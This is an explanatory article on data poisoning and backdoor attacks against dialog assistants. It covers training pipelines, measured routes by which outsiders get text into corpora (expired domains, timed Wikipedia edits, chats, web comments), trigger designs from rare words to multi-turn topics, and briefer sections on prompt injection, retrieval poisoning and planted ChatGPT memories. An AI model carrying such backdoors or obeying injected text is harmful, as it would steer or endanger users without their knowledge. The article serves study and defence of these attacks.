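# Data poisoning of language models and the integrity of deployed dialog assistants

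## How dialog assistants are trained and what poisoning means

Data poisoning means adding or altering training examples so that a model that learns from them behaves as an attacker wants. Dialog assistants such as ChatGPT are language models that answer people in conversation. They learn almost all of their behaviour from examples, many of which come from strangers: people who publish web pages, people who write practice dialogues for developers, and the assistants' own users. The first known poisoning attack, in 2006, targeted a program that learned to recognise computer worms, according to *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

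### From web text to a released assistant

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of one). Its weights, which are billions of internal numbers, determine those probabilities. Training adjusts the weights so that the model gives high probability to the text in the training data. In pretraining, the first stage, that text comes mostly from the web. Vassilev and colleagues cite an estimate that a model with 520 billion weights may need 11 trillion tokens, far more than any developer could read. At this stage, an outsider can control a web page, and therefore the full text of a training document, but cannot control whether a crawler collects the page or a filter discards it.

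A pretrained model continues text but does not yet reliably answer questions. Supervised fine-tuning trains it to do so on example prompts paired with the answers it should give. *Interactive Backdoor Attacks in LLM-Based Proactive Dialogue Systems* (Xia, Shang and Zhang, 2026) gives the objective for dialogues. Let h be the conversation up to some turn, r the answer in the training example at that turn, and π(r | h) the probability the model gives to r after h. Training adjusts the weights to maximize the sum of log π(r | h) over all turns. The formula does not depend on who wrote r, so an attacker's answer affects the weights in the same way as a legitimate one.

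Open models show where such examples come from. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a model from the Allen Institute for AI, lists 302,406 fine-tuning prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations, and 7,132 from OpenAssistant, a set of dialogues written by volunteers. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), a study that reused the Olmo 3 procedure, counts about 2.1 million fine-tuning examples in total, so WildChat supplies roughly one in seven. According to *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026), WildChat began as a million conversations that people who had opted in held with ChatGPT between April 2023 and May 2024. *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling* (2026) reports that a later edition has about 4.8 million conversations, of which about 3.2 million remain in the public release after toxicity filtering. An outsider could therefore contribute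 a prompt to the fine-tuning data by chatting, or a whole dialogue where a collection lets people write both sides.

Preference tuning follows. For InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that Vassilev and colleagues take as their example, people compared candidate answers and a reward model learned to predict their choices. Reinforcement learning then adjusted the assistant towards answers that the reward model scored highly. A dishonest comparison in such a pipeline affects the assistant indirectly, by distorting the scores it later learns from. Direct preference optimisation does without the separate reward model and trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The Olmo 3 procedure uses about 150,000 pairs, and 30,248 of the prompts come from WildChat. The developers built the pairs with a heuristic and with a GPT model as judge, so WildChat users did not choose the preferred answers. An outsider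 can control a rating when people judge the answers, but only a prompt when a program does.

After release, the developer keeps collecting data and periodically trains a new version. Some of that data may come from users of the old version, depending on the provider's policy and the users' settings. Some earlier systems learned from new inputs much faster. Vassilev and colleagues describe attacks on three systems that kept updating this way, Microsoft's chatbot Tay, Gmail's spam filter and the malware service VirusTotal. In each case, the attackers made their samples after the first release and relied on the next update to train on them. Periodic retraining gives a developer time to filter contributions before they affect the model, but the delay between a contribution and any harm may make the source harder to trace.

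### Poisoning, backdoors and triggers

In *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*, Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025) found that some researchers use "poisoning" only for tampering with data, while others include tampering with the training procedure. Fendley and colleagues call the second kind model poisoning, in which the attacker trains a bad model and gives the victim the finished product. In data poisoning, the victim trains the model using their own procedure, and the attacker supplies only examples. An attacker who can contribute only web pages, dialogues or ratings is limited to data poisoning.

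The target behaviour is whatever the attacker wants from the model, such as praising a product or complying with a request it should refuse. Some poisoned models show this behaviour all the time, or on every question about some subject. A backdoor is a learned behaviour that appears only under a condition the attacker chooses, called the trigger. The trigger can be a rare string such as "cf", an ordinary phrase, a style, a topic, or a sequence of turns. To plant a backdoor, the attacker writes examples that pair a prompt containing the trigger with the desired answer. The model learns the association from these examples and still learns normal behaviour from the rest of the data.

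Xia and colleagues define the attacker's aim by two conditions. Let h* be the conversation h with the trigger added, and r* the target answer. First, the attacker wants the ratio π(r* | h*) / π(r* | h) to be much greater than 1, so that the trigger makes the target answer far more likely. Second, to keep the attack hidden, the attacker wants the poisoned model's probabilities to stay close to those of a clean model on conversations without the trigger. This means a Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another) near zero.

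Sources disagree about who has to supply the trigger. The NIST taxonomy, in its part on predictive systems such as image classifiers, treats control over both the training data and the test input as a requirement of backdoor attacks. That seems too strict for assistants. In Xia and colleagues' work on psychological counselling, the trigger is a phrase that replaces expressions of similar meaning in what a client says. An ordinary user can therefore activate it by chance, without the attacker ever talking to the deployed system. The victims of such an attack are users who happen to say a common phrase, whereas a secret password would serve an attacker who wants to misuse the assistant.

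Security specialists also classify attacks by the property they damage. In the NIST taxonomy, an integrity violation forces a system to produce output that serves the attacker's objective, such as steering anxious users towards one clinic. An availability breakdown disrupts other users' timely and reliable access to the system's output, which is effectively what happens when an assistant answers everybody in gibberish. The taxonomy's index for generative AI lists data poisoning under both headings but lists backdoors under integrity and not availability. That placement is open to dispute. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models to emit gibberish after a trigger string and called this denial of service, the usual name for an attack on availability.

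Vassilev and colleagues note that availability poisoning of a classifier can usually be detected from its standard performance figures, because the whole model gets worse. A well-made backdoor is harder to detect this way because it barely changes those figures.

### What changes at release

A poisoned model harms nobody until it is released. Every user then gets answers from a model with the same weights, and other companies may build products on it, so one flaw caused by the training data can affect many users and products.

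Testing before release may well miss the effects of poisoning. Souly and colleagues observe that typical evaluations can fail to detect a behaviour that appears only under very specific conditions. *The Model Plants the Trigger* (2026) tracks scores on MT-Bench, a common test of conversational ability, across several poisoning rates and reaches a similar conclusion about backdoors in multi-turn conversations. If one prompt in a million contains the trigger, a test set of 10,000 prompts has about a 1 per cent chance of including it, while a service that handles 100 million prompts a day would receive about a hundred prompts that contain it.

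Retraining adds a further risk. If the released assistant gives a poisoned answer and the developer keeps that conversation as training data, the next version could learn from the answer without further effort by the attacker.

### What users can contribute

Instruction tuning (supervised fine-tuning on tasks and instructions) and training from human feedback both rely on crowdsourced material that developers do not fully control, a weakness that Liu, Mo and colleagues pointed out in *Mitigating Backdoor Threats to Large Language Models* (2024). The material from users consists of conversations, ratings and uploaded files, and developers' control over these varies considerably.

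In a conversation, the user controls the prompt and the assistant writes the answer. A developer may discard that answer and have another model write a new one. If the developer keeps the original answer, the user has some indirect influence over it, for instance by asking the assistant to repeat a passage or adopt a certain manner.

Users who rate answers choose among those that models have already written. Whether they also control the prompt depends on the setting. Arena Human Preference 140K, one of the collections in *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling*, pairs users' conversations with their verdicts on competing models from April to July 2025. In that collection, the same person asks the question and picks the winner. An attacker could therefore put a trigger into the prompt and reward a suitable answer, but would have to wait for a model to produce one.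 A paid rater who judges prompts chosen by the developer controls only the verdict. Each record in the Arena collection is a single judgement, and several may come from one long session, so the number of records overstates the number of independent people who contributed.

Uploaded files give an attacker the most control because they contain both prompt and answer. Some providers let customers fine-tune a model on their own examples, and Souly and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo this way through OpenAI's public interface. The result ordinarily affects only the customer's version of the model, so the more worrying attacker is a third party who slips a few rows into the customer's file. Xia and colleagues describe a scenario with the same degree of control, in which two colluding people play client and counsellor and write both sides of a session that the developer collects. The pair cannot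 alter anyone else's records or decide which sessions the developer keeps.

### Attacks that leave the weights alone

The attacks below also plant text where an assistant will read it, but they leave the model's weights unchanged. Common terminology blurs this difference from training-data poisoning. Even the NIST taxonomy uses the term "knowledge base poisoning" for an attack that involves no training.

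Prompt injection works because a language model receives instructions and data through the same channel. A user can type text that overrides the developer's instructions, or a third party can hide such text in a web page or an email that the assistant will read. The effect lasts as long as the text remains in the model's input.

Attackers can also poison the documents an assistant retrieves. Many assistants use retrieval-augmented generation, in which the system looks up documents relevant to a question and adds them to the model's prompt. Liu and colleagues point out that a model free of backdoors will still give compromised answers if its document collection is contaminated. Vassilev and colleagues describe an attack, Phantom, that needs only one poisoned document in the collection.

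Stored memory is a record of past conversations that an assistant consults when the same user returns. *Hacking ChatGPT by Planting False Memories into Its Data* (Schneier on Security, 2024) reports that a researcher found a way in 2024 to plant false entries in ChatGPT's stored memory. In his demonstration, the target only had to tell the assistant to open a link to a malicious image. The ChatGPT app for macOS then sent an outside server a copy of everything the user and the assistant wrote. The false entries were in one user's memory and did not affect other users' conversations.

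If an assistant is following malicious instructions in a web page, document or memory entry, deleting that source removes the cause, but a backdoor in the model's weights remains even after the training examples that produced it are deleted. Both problems can come from the same source. An assistant that finds a page with malicious instructions during a search may follow them for one conversation, and if a crawler stores the page for the next pretraining corpus, its text becomes training data. Someone who sees only a strange answer often cannot tell which of these happened.

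### How researchers score a backdoor

Suppose an attacker wants an assistant to recommend a certain brand of sleeping pill whenever a prompt contains the phrase "quiet harbour". A tester writes 100 prompts with the phrase, 100 with a similar but wrong one such as "quiet harvest", and 100 with neither. The assistant recommends the pill on 92 of the triggered prompts, so the attack success rate is 92 per cent. It behaves normally on 88 of the near-trigger prompts and 99 of the clean ones, so its near-trigger accuracy is 88 per cent and its clean accuracy is 99 per cent. Souly and colleagues use these three measures, and the attacker wants a perfect score on each. The 12 failures on near-trigger prompts show that the backdoor is imprecise, which makes users more likely to stumble on it and complain.

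An observed success rate of 92 per cent on 100 prompts is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 85 to 96 per cent. A clean model might also recommend the pill on a few of the triggered prompts, so the success rate is hard to interpret without the clean model's rate on the same prompts. Judging whether the target behaviour occurred is easy when the target is a switch from English to German, but harder when it is compliance with a harmful request, for which Souly and colleagues used GPT-4o as grader. High clean accuracy also does not prove that the model is otherwise unharmed. Fendley and colleagues argue that a single accuracy figure suits classifiers, but that models which generate text need several measures of clean performance.

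The poison count and the poisoning rate both measure the attacker's effort. The count is the absolute number of poisoned examples, and the rate is their share of the training data. The same count can give very different rates. Souly and colleagues backdoored models of several sizes with 250 documents, which made up 0.0035 per cent of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016 per cent for the largest. The rate also depends on whether the unit is a dialogue or a turn. Xia and colleagues test three attacks on counselling dialogues, with 1, 3 or 15 target answers in each poisoned dialogue. A hundred poisoned dialogues would therefore contain 100, 300 or 1,500 poisoned turns, although the rate per dialogue would be the same for all three.

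## Measurements of who can put text into the training data

Researchers who study poisoning usually add the bad examples to the training data themselves, but an outside attacker has to find a way to get them in. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) remarked that a very large literature assumes such access, and they set out to measure it. They examined two routes: buying web addresses that a dataset already lists, and editing Wikipedia shortly before a scheduled snapshot.

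### Expired addresses and timed edits

Some datasets are only lists of web addresses, each with a caption or label. Anyone training on such a dataset downloads the content from those addresses, perhaps years after the maintainer compiled the list, and the content may have changed by then. Domain names lapse when their owners stop paying, and a new owner can serve anything from the old address. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning, because the maintainer and the downloader see different things at the same address.

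"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical" reports a search for expired domains that an attacker could buy. Every domain in ten image datasets was looked up from two data centres, in May and again in August 2022, and counted as expired only if all four lookups failed. At 2023 prices, less than $60 a year would have bought control of at least 0.01 per cent of each dataset, or about 40,000 images in LAION-400M, a collection of some 400 million captioned images. COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect, so on the day it was released, 0.1 per cent of its images were already on expired domains that an attacker could have bought for under $1,000.

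An old list of image URLs is a useful target only if people still download from it. To check this, Carlini and colleagues bought six domains per dataset, answered every image request with "not found", and logged who sent the requests. Using a strict rule to separate dataset downloads from ordinary crawling, they identified more than 800 downloads in six months that an attacker could have poisoned. They also searched two of the datasets for existing poisoning and found no signs of it. The one suspicious domain belonged to a speculator who served advertisements.

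These percentages were measured on images, so they are weak evidence about the text that dialog assistants learn from. Common Crawl, the public archive of web pages behind many text corpora, stores the pages themselves, so someone who buys an expired domain cannot change the archived copies and can only hope that a later crawl includes their text. A more relevant case is Wikipedia, which forbids crawling of its live site and instead publishes periodic snapshots that developers train on. Editors usually remove vandalism within minutes, so an edit made at a random time is unlikely to end up in a snapshot. But the snapshot process goes through the articles in a fixed order at a steady pace, and Carlini and colleagues could predict to within about half an hour when it would reach most articles. An edit made just before the process reaches an article stays in the snapshot even if an editor reverts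 it soon afterwards.

The researchers estimated that 6.5 per cent of malicious edits to English Wikipedia articles would survive into the snapshot. They made no edits themselves, but combined their predictions of when articles would be copied with 18 months of Wikipedia's edit history, in which about 32 per cent of reversions took more than an hour. Of the 35 other language editions they examined, 22 were easier targets than English, with a median of 8.2 per cent and a maximum of 25.3 per cent. Smaller editions take less time to copy, so the timing is easier to predict.

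The 6.5 per cent estimate rests on conservative assumptions about timing, but almost all its other assumptions favour the attacker. To poison that share of the encyclopaedia, an attacker would have to try to edit every article, and Carlini and colleagues accept that rate limits and bans would probably prevent this. A smaller attack is more realistic, since placing the 250 documents that Souly and colleagues used would take roughly 3,800 edits at this average success rate.

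Souly and colleagues cite the estimate by Carlini and colleagues as up to 6.5 per cent of Wikipedia's tokens, or about 0.27 per cent of Dolma, an open pretraining corpus. However, Carlini and colleagues counted articles, not tokens. An attacker who adds a paragraph to an article controls only some of its tokens, so the share of tokens matches the share of articles only if the attacker replaces whole articles of typical length.

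The estimate depends just as heavily on Wikipedia's share of the training corpus. For 6.5 per cent of Wikipedia to be 0.27 per cent of Dolma, Wikipedia must supply about 4 per cent of that corpus. Carlini and colleagues give its share of the Pile, an older collection, as 1.5 per cent, which would reduce the attacker's share to about 0.1 per cent. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) put Wikipedia at 0.067 per cent of documents in Dolma 3, the newer corpus behind Olmo 3, which would reduce the attacker's share to about 0.004 per cent. These figures are not strictly comparable, because they mix shares of documents with shares of tokens and developers often give Wikipedia extra weight in training. They still affect how one reads the experiments in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, where Zhang, Rando and colleagues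 (2024) mostly assume an attacker who controls 0.1 per cent of the pretraining tokens and argue that this is achievable in practice. The 0.27 per cent figure would support them, but the Dolma 3 figure suggests that an attacker using Wikipedia alone might fall well short.

### What dataset maintainers changed

Six datasets now come with a cryptographic hash for each image, a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes. They are two collections of captioned images from Google, CC3M and CC12M, and four from the LAION project. Carlini and colleagues also added an optional hash check to img2dataset, the download tool that made about three quarters of the requests to their domains. When the check is on, the tool discards any file that no longer matches its hash, which defeats the expired-domain attack.

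Checking hashes discards a lot of data. Of the 3.3 million original images in CC3M, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million still matched their hashes. Most of the rest had probably changed for harmless reasons such as resizing. A developer who requires matching hashes would lose more than half of the images still online, and some will prefer to leave the check off. Three datasets that appeared after the first version of the paper had no hashes.

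For Wikipedia, Carlini and colleagues proposed copying articles in random order, or delaying each snapshot so that it could include later corrections. They calculated that editors would catch 90 per cent of vandalism in time with a one-day delay, compared with 50 per cent with a five-minute delay. Researchers at Wikimedia, the foundation that runs the site, acknowledged the weakness, but Carlini and colleagues report no change to the snapshot procedure. Common Crawl is harder to protect because it has no trusted original to compare with and no editors to revert bad pages.

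### Conversations and ratings

A provider decides what its users can contribute to the training data, and its privacy policy is the main public evidence of that decision. King, Klyman and colleagues (2025) read 28 policy documents from six American companies for *User Privacy and Large Language Models* and concluded that all six appear to train on consumers' chats by default. Anthropic had been the exception, using chats only from people who opted in, until it announced in August 2025 that it would switch to an opt-out.

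The table gives the results for four of the companies, based on their policies in May 2025 and Anthropic's later change. "Not stated" means King and colleagues found the policy silent or ambiguous, so the company may or may not follow the practice.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trains on consumer chats by default | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Offers a way to opt out | Yes | Yes | Unclear | Not stated |
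| Trains on user feedback, such as ratings | Not stated | Yes | Yes | Not stated |
| Trains on chats that people have annotated | Yes | Not stated | Yes | Not stated |
| Treatment of under-18s | Accounts from 13, no separate training rule | No accounts | Ages 13 to 18 only if they opt in | Accounts from 13, no separate training rule |

Google's entry on opting out is unclear because King and colleagues list an opt-out in their summary but write in their discussion that Google and Meta describe no clear way to opt out. They also warn that these policies change often. Anthropic reversed its default within months of when they read the policies in May 2025, so any entry in the table may differ from the terms in force in late 2026.

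Conversations from business accounts are usually exempt from training. OpenAI, for example, excludes organisations' data unless they opt in. An attacker would therefore use a consumer account, which is easy to get. The exemption keeps business customers' own conversations out of the training data, but it does not protect them from text that attackers plant through consumer accounts.

The filtering that companies disclose is about privacy. OpenAI and Anthropic indicate that they may remove identifying details from personal data before training, while Google and Meta make no such commitment. Deleting names and telephone numbers would not remove a trigger phrase or a false claim about a product. Google and OpenAI also say that people review some chats. A reviewer might notice an odd conversation, but probably not a common phrase that someone had paired with a certain kind of answer. King and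 colleagues were studying compliance with privacy law, so their results do not show that the companies lack defences against manipulation. Companies also have good reason not to publish details of such defences.

A company's policy shows what it allows itself to do, but not how likely an attacker's text is to enter the training data. King and colleagues note that ChatGPT had 700 million users in August 2025. A developer could fill a training set from a tiny fraction of their conversations, so one attacker's chats might never be included. Long storage improves the attacker's chances. Anthropic keeps chats for five years if the user has not opted out, so a planted conversation could be eligible for several rounds of training.

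### Hired annotators and volunteers

People who are paid to write example dialogues or compare answers have much more direct access to the training data than ordinary users do, but there is little evidence about them. Souly and colleagues point out that fine-tuning data often comes from outside contractors, whom an attacker could infiltrate, but call the practical feasibility "less well studied". Zhang and colleagues consider attacks on post-training data less practical because companies often verify that data by hand and curate it heavily. Both positions are plausible, but neither group measured anything to support its own.

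Two papers offer indirect evidence on who can put text into the training data. King and colleagues cite press interviews in which contract workers who reviewed chats for Meta said they routinely saw information that identified users. Outside workers therefore do read conversations, but this does not show that they can change what a model learns from them. Zhang and colleagues used HH-RLHF, a public set of human judgements about assistants' answers, for safety training and found that some of the preferred answers were unsafe, so they had to remove them with a separate classifier. The unsafe preferences more likely came from disagreement or carelessness than from sabotage, and a public dataset may be a poor guide to the private ones that companies pay for.

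Volunteer collections such as OpenAssistant are open to strangers by design. Xia and colleagues do not establish how often their colluding client and counsellor would get past a collection's checks. It would be useful to know how many examples one person can contribute, how many of those a second person reads, and how many deliberately bad ones are accepted. A researcher could measure this by submitting harmless marked examples with the organiser's consent, much as Carlini and colleagues bought domains and served nothing from them. There seems to be no published study of this kind.

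### From submitted text to training text

Graf and colleagues estimated how much text is lost before it reaches a corpus when it is submitted in one common way, as comments on other people's web pages. Their method, HALFLIFE, multiplies the probabilities that a page accepts comments, that the comment remains after software reduces the page to plain text, and that the page then passes the developer's filters.

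Researchers scanned 181,857 pages from a recent Common Crawl release and found comments on 3.4 per cent. In saved copies of such pages, they replaced real comments with short questions and answers, about 37 words on average, and ran the copies through the tools that produced Dolma 3. Text extraction preserved 71.9 per cent of the planted comments. Rule-based filters then kept 28.8 per cent of the pages, language filters kept 40.4 per cent of the remainder, and a quality filter kept 47.1 per cent of those, leaving about 5.5 per cent. Removing duplicate documents made no further difference. About 0.13 per cent of all pages (0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055) would therefore carry a planted comment into the training data. The filters kept only slightly more of the pages with their original comments, 7.2 per cent, so they were mostly discarding pages for reasons unrelated to the planted comments.

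Graf and colleagues calculate that an attacker who wanted 250 poisoned documents in the corpus would have to try between 100,000 and a million pages. That range seems too high because it includes pages without comments, which are the large majority. On the same figures, an attacker who tried only pages with comments would succeed about 4 per cent of the time and need some 6,300 attempts. In another respect the range seems too low, because the poisoned documents in the experiments of Souly and colleagues averaged 1,680 tokens. A 37-word comment at the bottom of an innocent article is a much weaker dose, and 250 of them may not be enough.

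Graf and colleagues posted nothing on real websites, so the estimate also doesn't account for moderators and bot detection, which would stop some comments. They tested only one set of filters, and companies' own crawlers and filters may behave differently.

Graf and colleagues found that automated advertisements, which also place outsiders' text on web pages, do not reach the corpus, because their main content never appears in the extracted text. Some developers have a model rewrite web text before training. In one test, this removed gibberish attacks but preserved about two thirds of the planted claims that favoured one thing over another.

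People who try to sabotage crawlers are unsure whether it works. Some run tools that generate misleading text, or tarpits (sites built to trap a crawler in endless generated pages). *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) identifies four online discussion threads in which participants doubted that this text reaches training data, and one in which someone said it does.

A document that passes every filter may still not be used for training. Zhang and colleagues trained their models on 100 billion tokens sampled from Dolma, about 5 per cent of the corpus. If an attacker had placed 250 documents in Dolma, a random sample of that size would have contained about 12 of them.

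## Experiments on what can trigger a textual backdoor

An attacker who gets examples into the training data can use almost any feature of text that a model can recognise to trigger the planted behaviour. Fendley and colleagues distinguish concrete triggers from meta-triggers. A concrete trigger comes from a fixed operation on the text, such as inserting "cf". A meta-trigger is any text that fits a description, such as being in a certain style or about politics. A text search can find a known concrete trigger but not a meta-trigger, because a meta-trigger has no fixed string.

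This comparison of the kinds of trigger uses a hypothetical attack that makes an assistant recommend a certain brand of saucepan. The ordinary prompt is "How long do I boil an egg?"

### Words, sentences, structure, style and punctuation

With a rare word as the trigger, the prompt becomes "How long do I vq boil an egg?" The trigger is easy to learn because the model only has to link the recommendation to one token that rarely appears elsewhere. It is also easy to notice, because a stray token looks like a typing error.

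A fixed sentence is a little less conspicuous as a trigger. For example, "My neighbour owns two canoes" could be placed before the question "How long do I boil an egg?" The model must respond to the whole sentence and not to every mention of canoes. A person who reads one such example may take the sentence for small talk, but anyone who sees it in hundreds of examples will wonder why it is there.

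A backdoor's trigger can be a sentence structure, which leaves no repeated string in the poisoned data. For example, the trigger might be an opening subordinate clause, as in "If I want to eat an egg, how long do I boil it?" *Hidden Killer* (Qi et al., 2021) introduced this kind of trigger. The model has to respond to the grammar regardless of the words. Ordinary users also write such sentences, so they will set off the backdoor by accident unless the attacker chooses an unusual structure.

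When the trigger is a writing style, the model must learn to recognize a mixture of vocabulary, grammar and rhythm in which no single feature is essential. An archaic style, for example, might produce the question "Pray tell, how long must an egg abide in the pot?" Liu and colleagues mention attacks that rewrote text in the style of the Bible. A reader would notice that style at once, but a modern style can pass for normal prose and is then harder to spot than an unusual structure.

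Punctuation is a smaller change, such as a space before the question mark: "How long do I boil an egg ?" It belongs with the character-level triggers in Liu and colleagues' survey. The pattern is simple for a model to learn, probably simpler than a style. Readers tend to skim over it, but a program that tidies spacing would remove it without anyone knowing it was there. French speakers, who put a space before question marks in their own language, might trigger the backdoor out of habit.

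The studies that introduced rare-word, sentence, structure and style triggers between 2019 and 2021 are now mainly of historical interest. They attacked classifiers, which choose from a short list of labels such as "positive" and "negative", so the backdoor only had to change the label. A backdoor in an assistant has to produce a whole answer that shows the target behaviour and still fits the question.

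Kim and Lee (2026), in *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors*, tested four of the old triggers on newer models. They fine-tuned Llama2-7B and Qwen3-8B, two open models with 7 and 8 billion weights, on Alpaca, a set of 52,000 instructions with answers. They had poisoned 20 per cent of it so that triggered prompts received rude answers. They used GPT-4o to judge the models' answers to 218 test instructions. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary prompts that a model answered properly. Without poisoning, it was 57.8 per cent for Llama2-7B and 90.4 per cent for Qwen3-8B, and the models almost never gave rude answers.

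| Trigger | Llama2-7B: attack success | Llama2-7B: clean accuracy | Qwen3-8B: attack success | Qwen3-8B: clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare word ("cf") | 83.5% | 54.6% | 48.6% | 84.9% |
| Fixed sentence | 96.3% | 50.9% | 82.1% | 80.7% |
| Sentence structure | 96.3% | 56.9% | 87.6% | 83.5% |
| Style of GPT-4o | 83.5% | 42.2% | 60.6% | 78.0% |

The rare-word trigger, supposedly the easiest to learn, was the least successful on Qwen3-8B. The easiest trigger to remove depended on the defence. On Llama2-7B, a filter that deletes improbable words cut the rare-word trigger's success rate to 29.4 per cent, but the style trigger's only to 53.7 per cent. Further training on 128 clean examples cut the style trigger's rate to 1.8 per cent but left the rare-word trigger's at 80.3 per cent. The sentence-structure trigger's rate stayed above 85 per cent under both defences.

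Kim and Lee also trained the models to refuse triggered prompts. The poisoned model's refusal rate of 87.2 per cent for the sentence-structure trigger overstates the backdoor's effect, because rewriting a prompt to fit a grammatical template can destroy its meaning. In their example, a question about a car's average speed becomes a statement with no question in it. An unpoisoned Llama2-7B refused 33.0 per cent of the restructured prompts, compared with at most 5.5 per cent for the other triggers, so some of the poisoned model's refusals are ordinary reactions to garbled questions.

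The style trigger had a different problem. When the target was refusal, the clean accuracy of Llama2-7B fell from 57.8 to 16.5 per cent. GPT-4o's prose resembles ordinary well-written prose, which is probably why the model refused many prompts that GPT-4o had not written or edited. Models may not reliably detect a trigger that people cannot distinguish from normal writing.

### A topic as the trigger

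If the trigger is a topic, every question about eggs produces the saucepan recommendation, however the user phrases it. The model must recognise the subject, which language models already do well. The poisoned prompts look ordinary, so a reader has to notice a slant in the answers. The narrowest topic is a named person or company, and an investigator who suspects a particular name can at least search for it.

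Yan, Yadav and colleagues (2023), in *Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection*, turned topic triggers into a general method. The attacker chooses a set of instructions X, such as all those about Joe Biden, and a "virtual prompt" p, such as "Describe Joe Biden negatively." If x is a user's instruction, the poisoned model M should behave as follows:

- M(x) = the answer to x followed by p, if x is in X
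- M(x) = the normal answer to x, otherwise

The user never types the request p, and nobody else adds it to the model's input. To make the poisoned data, Yan and colleagues had ChatGPT write varied instructions about the topic. They attached p to each instruction and had an older OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, answer it. They then deleted p and kept only the instruction and the slanted answer, so a model trained on these pairs had to infer the missing request. They replaced randomly chosen Alpaca examples with the pairs and fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on the modified dataset.

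Poisoning 52 examples, 0.1 per cent of the training data, raised the share of negative answers to questions about Biden from 0 to 40 per cent. With 26 examples the share reached 26 per cent, and with 520 it levelled off at 44.5 per cent. The same number of examples raised the share of negative answers about OpenAI from 6 to 72 per cent, but about abortion only from 10 to 32 per cent. Yan and colleagues suggest that a model's opinions on a subject are easier to override when its pretraining data contains little about it.

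The test for each topic had 200 instructions, and ChatGPT rated the sentiment of the answers. Sampling error alone gives the 40 per cent figure a range of about 33 to 47. The figure could hardly have reached 100, since some questions asked for plain facts, such as which president Biden had served under.

Yan and colleagues ran several comparisons that make the result more convincing. When they openly added the virtual prompt to an unpoisoned model's input, only 11 per cent of its answers about Biden were negative. With the same addition, text-davinci-003 reached 44 per cent, so poisoning brought the small model up to the level of the model that had written its training examples. When they paired the slanted training answers with randomly chosen instructions instead of instructions about Biden, the rate was only 10.5 per cent.

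The attack also had little effect on neighbouring topics. Negative answers about Kamala Harris rose by 1.5 percentage points and those about Donald Trump by 0.5. The largest spillover was from OpenAI to DeepMind, at 5.3 points. GPT-4 rated the poisoned model's answers to general instructions about as highly as before, but its ratings of the answers about Biden fell from 7.3 to 5.3 out of 10. When Yan and colleagues read the answers, they found the bias hard to identify without outside sources.

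How well the attack works depends on what else the training data contains about the topic. Alpaca has just seven instructions that mention Biden. With 0.5 per cent of the data poisoned, adding as many unbiased Biden examples as poisoned ones cut negative answers from 44.5 to 21.5 per cent, and adding twice as many cut them to 13 per cent. A commercial assistant has probably trained on far more than seven examples about a president, but perhaps on none about a small clinic or a local candidate, so obscure names may be easier targets than famous ones. Yan and colleagues also tested the attack on one commercial model, GPT-3.5-turbo, through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. Negative answers about Biden reached 29 per cent, compared with 0.5 per cent for the unpoisoned model.

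Everyday features of a request other than its topic can also trigger a backdoor. In *Cancerous Backdoor Attack*, Imu, Nahid and colleagues (2026) describe an earlier attack, BrieFool, that activates when a user asks for an answer of a certain length or in a certain language.

### Several triggers together

An attacker can also require two conditions at once, so that the saucepan appears only if a prompt mentions both eggs and Portugal. To teach the model that neither is enough alone, the attacker needs training examples that pair just one of the conditions with a normal answer. A tester who tries suspicious words one at a time will not trigger the backdoor.

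Without such counterexamples, a model may learn the behaviour without linking it to the trigger. Kong, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Wolf Hidden in Sheep's Conversations*, tested a backdoor meant to make a model comply with harmful requests only when three phrases appeared together. Llama-3-8B complied with 65.0 per cent of the requests when the phrases were present and 72.5 per cent when they were absent, because the poisoned examples had weakened its safety training. After Kong and colleagues added examples of refusals to the training data, it complied with 66.7 per cent of requests with the phrases and none without them. The attack success rate with the phrases present was similar in both cases, so that rate alone cannot show whether a model has learned a backdoor.

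### Triggers spread over a conversation

In a chat, a backdoor's trigger conditions can arrive in separate messages. For example, a user might ask about eggs, get a normal answer, and mention Portugal two messages later. The model has to connect the new message with the earlier one, and each message looks even more innocent than a single prompt containing both subjects.

Hao, Yang and Lin (2024), in *Exploring Backdoor Vulnerabilities of Chat Models*, tested this with two pairs of topics. In one, a harmful question about robbery or drugs came first, and the model was meant to refuse it but answer a later harmful question about the other subject. In the other, an innocent conversation about banks came before a harmful question about robbery. For each pair, they wrote 2,000 poisoned conversations and mixed them with normal data, which included 10,000 helpful conversations, 10,000 refusals of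 harmful requests, and a smaller set in which a trigger topic appeared alone and got a safe answer. About 8 per cent of the training data was poisoned.

The poisoned version of Vicuna-7B, an open chat model, gave the harmful answer in 94 of 100 test conversations for the first pair of trigger topics and 93 for the second, compared with 12 and 3 for an unpoisoned version. It still refused 96 per cent of harmful requests when only one trigger topic was present. The backdoor worked less often in a smaller model, TinyLlama-1.1B, succeeding in 76 and 86 per cent of tests. Training Vicuna on a further 20,000 clean examples reduced its success rates only to 72 and 71 per cent.

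It is less certain what the models learned from the conversations about banks. They may have linked banks with robbery, or they may have learned to answer a robbery question whenever it followed a friendly exchange on any topic. Testing them with a conversation about gardening before the robbery question would help distinguish these explanations.

In *Securing Multi-turn Conversational Language Models From Distributed Backdoor Triggers*, Tong, Xu and colleagues (2024) extended the idea to three triggers that activate the backdoor only together. Searching for the trigger then takes many more tests, because 1,000 suspicious phrases can form about 500,000 pairs and 166 million sets of three, before considering their order or the turns in which they appear.

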